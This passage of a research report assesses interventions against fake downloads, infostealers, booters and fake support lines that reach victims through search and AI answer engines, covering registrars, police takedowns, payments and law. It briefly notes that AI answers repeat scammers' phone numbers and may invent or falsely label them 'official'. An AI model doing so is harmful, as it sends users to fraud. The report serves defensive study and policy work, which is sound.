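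An outsider also can't easily see what a particular user saw. The engine may use the user's location or facts it has saved about them, and the version researchers reach through a programming interface may differ from the one in the app. ChatGPT and Gemini don't show every page they retrieved, so a researcher may not be able to tell whether a malicious page was missing from the index or the model left it out of the answer.

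The companies could make audits easier without publishing people's conversations. They could let approved researchers run a fixed set of questions on the live product, and publish how many malicious links they found and how long each had been appearing. They could also keep the links from each answer for a few months, so a victim could show where a false address or phone number came from.

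## Which interventions outside the answer engine still work?

Improving an answer engine protects only its own users. Someone who reaches the same fake download through an ordinary search result, an ad or a YouTube description still gets the malware. An intervention further along the value chain can protect all of these people, because the routes often end at the same few servers, phone numbers or wallets.

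The fake HWMonitor campaign had over 150 domains, but according to Microsoft, the download buttons fetched their files from subdomains of one domain, gleeze.com. Dynu, the company behind gleeze.com, offers dynamic DNS, which lets a customer point a ready-made web address at any computer. The malware received commands from another gleeze.com address. If Dynu had switched off these addresses, the buttons would have stopped working for visitors from both Google and chatbots.

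Coverage would have been excellent, but the operators could have recovered quickly. Linked campaigns were already using giize.com, a similar domain, and a new subdomain takes minutes to set up at almost no cost. Of the four conditions for a working chokepoint, slow replacement is the one that most other links in the value chain also fail.

### Suspending domains

Registrars now have a clearer duty to act than they did when eNom suspended pharmacy domains in 2010. ICANN, which coordinates the domain name system, changed its contracts in 2024. ICANN GAC's *DNS Abuse Mitigation*, a briefing for the governments that advise ICANN, explains that registrars and the registries that run endings such as .com must now stop or disrupt abuse. Abuse here includes phishing and malware, so a fake FanGauge page would count, but a store selling counterfeit handbags wouldn't.

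The Domain Name System Research Federation (DNSRF) measured how soon phishing and malware domains stopped working after they appeared on security blocklists. *Are DNS Abuse Mitigation Efforts Keeping Up?* reports that between September 2024 and March 2025, the share disabled within 24 hours of being listed rose from 11% to 22%, and the share disabled within a week rose from 18% to 48%. The average time was eight days. DNSRF says it's too early to credit the new contracts for the improvement.

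DNSRF considers eight days far too slow because other research puts the average life of a malicious domain at four to six hours. But about four-fifths of the domains DNSRF studied still worked a day after they appeared on a blocklist, so most lasted longer than that average. The four-to-six-hour average may fit phishing campaigns sent by text message, which end the same day. A poisoned download page needs time to rank, so it probably earns money for longer.

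Suppose a fake download page would have lasted 60 days. If somebody lists it on day 10 and the registrar suspends it on day 18, the criminal loses 70% of its earnings. The criminal also loses any ranking the page had built up, because here the lookalike site is both the doorway and the landing site. Registrars may be more useful against fake downloads than the 24-hour figures suggest, if someone reports the page.

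They're less useful against hacked sites, because suspending a dentist's domain also takes the dentist's legitimate website offline. The contracts also don't cover a company like Dynu when it hands out subdomains of its own domain.

Police have started cleaning hacked sites themselves. The Hacker News' *Amadey and StealC Malware Network Disrupted, 27M Stolen Credentials Recovered* (2026) reports that they cleaned nearly 15,000 WordPress sites infected with SocGholish malware. Otto's *International operation dismantles malware networks, exposes 6.4 million stolen credentials* (2026) reports that in November they cleaned another 681 sites, which Gootloader's operators had used to host fake legal documents. If criminals still retook 12% of cleaned sites within 30 days, as they did in 2014 and 2015, they would have reinfected about 1,800 of the 15,000.

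### Borrowed reputations

A criminal who can't get a new domain to rank can use a site that people already trust. Few code-hosting sites are as trusted as GitHub, and its accounts are free. Trend Micro's *Back to Business* describes criminals who spread the infostealer Lumma by creating GitHub accounts and projects automatically, often with AI-written descriptions. When GitHub removed the fake OpenClaw installer, somebody put up another project with the same name the next day.

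GitHub could make accounts harder to replace by not letting new ones offer ready-to-run programs. There seems to be no published test of this restriction, and it might not have stopped the OpenClaw installer, whose account was already at least four months old.

Criminals use the remote-access tool ScreenConnect because IT departments use it too, so its presence on a computer doesn't prove that anything is wrong. In the HWMonitor campaign, the installed copies connected to a server the attackers controlled, so its maker couldn't stop them just by closing an account on its own servers. It might have been able to cancel the software licence, but the attackers could have switched to one of the many other remote-access tools. Losing ScreenConnect might have made them easier to detect, but it probably wouldn't have ended the mining.

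Code-signing certificates look more promising at first. A certificate lets the operating system identify the company that made a program, and the issuer is supposed to check that company's identity. A criminal who loses a certificate may need a new shell company to get another, much as a pharmacy might after losing its merchant account.

But two of the best-documented attacks didn't depend on a certificate. The fake HWMonitor download included the genuine program, which loaded a malicious file from the same folder, so revoking the program's certificate would only have hurt its real developer. The poisoned chats avoided macOS's checks by having users paste a command.

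### Taking down the infostealers

Thieves who rent an infostealer rely on its developer's servers and control panel, so police and software companies have tried to cut off access to them. In May 2025 they seized or blocked about 2,300 domains used by the infostealer Lumma. SiliconANGLE (2025) quotes an estimate that Lumma had stolen data from nearly 400,000 Windows computers since March. Check Point reports that Lumma's customers began complaining on 15 May that they couldn't reach their servers.

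The disruption was brief. Among Trend Micro's customers, the number of accounts Lumma targeted dipped slightly in May and returned to its usual level in June and July. Lumma's developer said that the main server was in a country beyond the police's reach, but that the police had broken in remotely and wiped its disks twice. Lumma's operators had hidden many of its domains behind Cloudflare, an internet company that took part in the operation. Afterwards they relied more on other hosts, including Russian ones.

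Lumma's activity fell much more sharply in September, after someone leaked personal details of its alleged core members. Trend Micro found that many customers moved to two rivals, Vidar and StealC. Lumma was growing again by late October. SecurityWeek reports that there are more than 30 infostealers, some renting for as little as $60 a month, and that Vidar accounted for over 73% of infected devices in the first two months of 2026.

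The leak may have hurt Lumma more than the loss of its domains, because customers have to trust the developer with their stolen data and perhaps their identities. The two events were only four months apart, though, and Sophos suggests that both may have contributed to the fall in logs stolen with Lumma.

Operation Endgame, a series of international police actions against malware, has targeted many of the other suppliers. The details below come from Fortune (2024), Eurojust's *Coordinated action to take down the most dangerous malware variants* (2025), TechRadar's *Operation Endgame 3.0 push takes down more cybercrime servers, disrupting criminal gangs*, Operation Endgame's website and Otto. The evidence about Rhadamanthys comes from SpyCloud's *Peers Held, StealC Didn’t*.

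| Round | Targets | What police took | What happened later |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Programs that install other malware, including SmokeLoader | Over 100 servers and 2,000 domains; four arrests | Police used a seized database to find SmokeLoader's customers |
| May 2025 | Several kinds of malware, including DanaBot | Over 300 servers and €3 million in cryptocurrency | DanaBot returned |
| November 2025 | Rhadamanthys, VenomRAT and Elysium | Servers and domains; one arrest | Rhadamanthys was still infecting computers in June 2026 |
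| June 2026 | SocGholish, Amadey and StealC | Servers, domains and over €41 million in cryptocurrency | Police had to act against StealC again in November |
| November 2026 | CastleRAT, Gootloader and StealC | 235 servers and 257 domains | Too early to say |

The most detailed evidence on recovery concerns StealC. SpyCloud, a security company that collects stolen logs, saw an average of 389 StealC infections a day before the June takedown and 162 a day afterwards. Infections by rival infostealers held steady, which suggests that something specific to StealC caused the fall.

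StealC had already shrunk by more than 90% between January and the takedown, so some of the fall afterwards may have been the same decline continuing. SpyCloud suspects that customers had left for newer products, or had left because researchers publicised embarrassing flaws in StealC's control panel. It estimates that the takedown had prevented about 900 infections by 5 July. SpyCloud also contributes data to Operation Endgame, so it isn't neutral.

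It's also unclear how small StealC had become. Infosecurity Magazine's *Europol-Led Operation Endgame Takes Down StealC and Amadey Infostealers* reports that Microsoft linked StealC and Amadey to over 140,000 infected computers in the first two weeks of May. At the rate in SpyCloud's data, StealC would have infected only about 5,000 computers in that time. SpyCloud counts only infections that stole data, and Microsoft's figure includes Amadey, but those differences may not explain such a large gap.

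Infosecurity Magazine's *Infostealers Harvest 1.7 Billion Credentials in Six Months* reports that the security company Flashpoint counted 7.4 million devices infected with infostealers of all kinds in the first half of 2026, 27% more than in the previous six months. The takedowns hadn't stopped the trade from growing, though it might have grown faster without them.

### A market where researchers could count the attacks

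The criminal market for booters provides better evidence about takedowns. Booters are websites that sell denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website or home connection with traffic until it stops working. Many of these attacks bounce traffic off badly configured machines, so researchers can set up decoys and count the attacks that try to use them. Booters also resemble infostealers as a business, since customers pay for a subscription and can easily switch to a rival.

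*Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) examined five years of attacks, and *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) studied two later waves of seizures. Both papers used the trend and the season to estimate how many attacks to expect each week, then compared that estimate with the actual number.

| Intervention | Fall in attacks worldwide | How long it lasted |
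|---|---|---|
| October 2016: a large hacking forum closes its booter section | 30% | 13 weeks |
| April 2018: police seize one big booter and arrest its alleged operators | 21% | 3 weeks |
| December 2018: the FBI seizes 15 domains and announces three arrests | 32% | 10 weeks |
| December 2022: the FBI seizes 49 domains, with several arrests | 20–40% | About 6 weeks at most |
| May 2023: police seize 13 more domains | No clear fall | – |

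After the 2022 seizures, 25 of the 48 booters came back, half of them within 19 hours. Their new domains attracted 80–90% fewer visitors than the old ones, but the total number of attacks recovered, apparently because new booters opened. After the second wave of seizures, all 11 seized booters returned. Some operators prepare for seizures. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019) describes a booter that had registered a spare domain six months before the 2018 seizure. Three days after the seizure, the spare was among the world's million most popular sites.

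The percentages are less certain than they look. Collier and colleagues looked for unusual drops in attacks and then matched them to events, which makes it easier to mistake a coincidence for an effect. Attacks also often drop around Christmas, and two of the seizures were in December. Both models adjust for the season, but Vu and colleagues still treat their estimate as an upper limit on the takedown's effect.

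A search ad campaign provides stronger evidence of cause and effect. From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency paid for Google ads, shown only in Britain, warning people who searched for booters that the attacks were illegal. Attacks on British addresses stopped growing, while attacks on American ones kept rising. According to Vu and colleagues, the ads cost only a few thousand pounds, but the effect disappeared soon after they ended.

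Those ads probably worked because many customers were young and thought booters were legal. People who rent infostealers know they are breaking the law. It might make more sense to aim ads at potential victims, showing the official web address to anyone who searches for a popular free program, though nobody seems to have tried this.

Seizing a domain probably hurts a booter more than it hurts a poisoned download site. The booter's regular customers know the old address and have to find the new one. Visitors to a fake FanGauge page have never been there before, and its operators can point any doorways at a replacement.

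### Disconnecting a phone number

Fake support lines may be easier to stop at a single point than fake downloads. Scammers plant the same phone number on many web pages, and AI answers sometimes still include it after those pages are deleted. If the phone company disconnects the number, every copy becomes harmless at once.

A new phone number is cheap, but the scammer has to plant it on all those pages again and wait for search engines to crawl them. Investigators can also detect these scams fairly easily by calling the number and asking about a booking, much as others made test purchases from pharmacies.

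Disconnecting scammers' phone numbers requires a rule that makes the phone company act quickly, and that rule is missing. Much of the recent effort against phone fraud, such as checking that a caller's displayed number is real, deals with calls that scammers make, but here the victim makes the call. The phone company would also need to check each report, or a business could get a competitor disconnected by lying.

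No one seems to have published measurements of how quickly phone companies disconnect such numbers, or of how much the scammers lose when they do. In a fairly cheap experiment, researchers could report a random half of the false numbers they find and compare how long each half keeps working and appearing in AI answers.

### Cards, coins and stolen logs

Card payments are still the best chokepoint for a fake shop that wants to stay in business, and evidence from the booter market gives this some extra support. PayPal closed accounts linked to booters, and earlier research cited by Collier and colleagues found that only 11% of one booter's former PayPal customers switched to Bitcoin. Even so, that booter probably stayed profitable until police arrested its operators. People buying shoes are presumably even less willing than booter customers to pay in Bitcoin.

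Thomas and colleagues expected victims to fight back hardest against schemes closest to outright theft, for example by disputing a charge. Cryptocurrency has made this less true, because people whose wallets are stolen have no charge to dispute. Police can sometimes find and recover the coins, as they did in June 2026. An exchange can freeze the coins only if it receives them and knows they were stolen.

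Mining pools are another possible chokepoint. A pool combines the work of many computers and shares the rewards, so miners earn a steadier income than they would alone. If hundreds of home computers in different countries all mine for one wallet, the pool's operators might notice and refuse to pay. But the criminal could switch pools, or route the computers' traffic through one server so that they look like a single large customer. Microsoft doesn't name the pool in the HWMonitor campaign or say whether anyone contacted it.

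Thieves also need somewhere to sell stolen logs. In the booter data, closing a forum's marketplace had the longest-lasting effect of any intervention, at 13 weeks. This effect might not carry over to infostealers, whose customers are probably more professional than the teenagers who bought attacks on other gamers. Lumma's operators also moved from public forums to more private channels after the May 2025 takedown.

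### When the help comes too late

Many of these interventions begin only after someone has been harmed. Shutting down an infostealer's server protects future visitors but doesn't recover passwords already stolen.

Victims may not hear about the theft for a long time. Shadowserver's *StealC Historical Bot Infections Special Report* (2026) went out on 24 June 2026 and covered data that StealC had probably stolen since 4 July 2025. Anyone infected at the start of that period could have waited almost a year for a warning. A late warning can still help if nobody has used the stolen password yet, but it won't recover cryptocurrency that has already been taken.

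An intervention against crypto theft therefore has to come before the infection, or at least before the thief moves the coins. Defenders have more time to act on stolen corporate logins, because the thief often has to find a buyer first.

### What does the law require?

The law mostly puts duties on banks and on companies that host harmful material. It's much less clear what duties a company has when its model includes a harmful link in an answer. There doesn't seem to be a ruling in the EU, the UK or the US on who pays when such a link leads to a theft.

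In the EU, the Digital Services Act protects a host from liability for what its users post, unless it knows the material is illegal and fails to act quickly. Hosts must give people a way to report illegal material. GitHub, or an AI company that hosts shared chats, therefore takes a legal risk if it ignores a report. The largest search engines, including Google and Bing, must also assess and reduce the risk that their services spread illegal content. Users can seek compensation for a loss, but they would have to prove that the company breached the Act and that the breach caused the loss.

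In November 2025, EU negotiators also agreed that an online platform should repay a bank that has reimbursed a fraud victim, if the platform knew about the fraudulent content and left it up. This would give platforms a financial reason to act, as Visa's fines did for banks. It isn't clear that an answer engine would count as a platform under these rules.

The EU's new product liability rules treat software as a product and apply to products sold from 9 December 2026. They cover injury, damaged property and destroyed data, but not a purely financial loss, so someone whose bank account was emptied probably couldn't rely on them.

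Britain's Online Safety Act requires search services to reduce the risk that people encounter illegal content, including fraud. The regulator, Ofcom, said in November 2024 that AI tools that search several websites can count as search services. Ofcom can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue, but the money doesn't go to fraud victims.

British banks face a more direct cost. Since October 2024 they have had to reimburse most people who are tricked into making a domestic bank transfer, up to £85,000, with the sending and receiving banks splitting the cost. The receiving bank now loses money when it gives a scammer an account, which meets the fourth condition for a chokepoint. The rule doesn't cover cryptocurrency stolen from a wallet.

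American law is the most protective of search companies. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally prevents people from suing an online service over information somebody else provided. In *Marshall's Locksmith v. Google* (2019), locksmiths sued Google, Microsoft and Yahoo, alleging that they showed fake locksmiths in their search results and maps. A federal appeals court ruled that Section 230 protected the companies, even though they had turned the scammers' information into map locations.

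An answer engine also writes new sentences. If it copies a scammer's phone number from a web page, the company running it could argue that the number is still somebody else's information. That argument is weaker if the engine labels the number "official" without support from any source, and weaker still if it made up the number.

Warnings to users may also protect AI companies. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a Georgia court rejected a radio host's defamation claim over a story ChatGPT had made up, partly because OpenAI had warned users about mistakes. Defamation has its own rules, so the case is weak evidence of how a court would treat someone who lost money through a link.

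### Old interventions and their present counterparts

| Earlier intervention | Present counterpart | Who controls it | Evidence for the counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demoting doorway pages | Removing harmful pages from the indexes behind AI answers | Google, Microsoft and other index owners | Weak; no measurement of the effect on AI answers |
| Warning labels and browser blocks | Checking links before an answer appears; blocking downloads | Answer engine and browser companies | Moderate in tests, but with many false alarms |
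| Seizing stores' domains | Suspending fake login and download domains | Registrars, registries and dynamic DNS companies | Moderate on speed; weak on losses prevented |
| Cleaning hacked sites | The same, now with police help | Site owners, hosting companies and police | Weak; counts of sites cleaned, but not of visitors protected |
| Deleting doorways one by one | Removing fake code projects and shared chats | GitHub and AI companies | Weak; a few cases, with quick replacement |
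| Closing merchant accounts | The same, for fake shops | Banks and card networks | Strong for counterfeit software in 2011–12; weak for shops that soon disappear |
| Limiting chargebacks for fake antivirus sellers | Freezing stolen coins; refusing to pay suspicious miners | Exchanges and mining pools | Weak for exchanges; none for mining pools |
| Seizing booters' domains | Taking down infostealers' servers | Police, with Microsoft and other companies | Moderate; short disruptions, after which customers switch to rivals |
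| Closing a forum's booter section | Closing markets for stolen logs | Forum owners, messaging companies and police | Moderate for booters; untested for logs |
| Warning booter customers with search ads | Showing official addresses to people searching for downloads | Search companies and software developers | Fairly strong for booters; untested for downloads |
| Deleting pages with false support numbers | Disconnecting the numbers | Phone companies | No published measurement |
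| Detecting malware with antivirus software | Cancelling abused remote-access licences and signing certificates | Software makers and certificate issuers | No published measurement; some attacks avoid certificates altogether |
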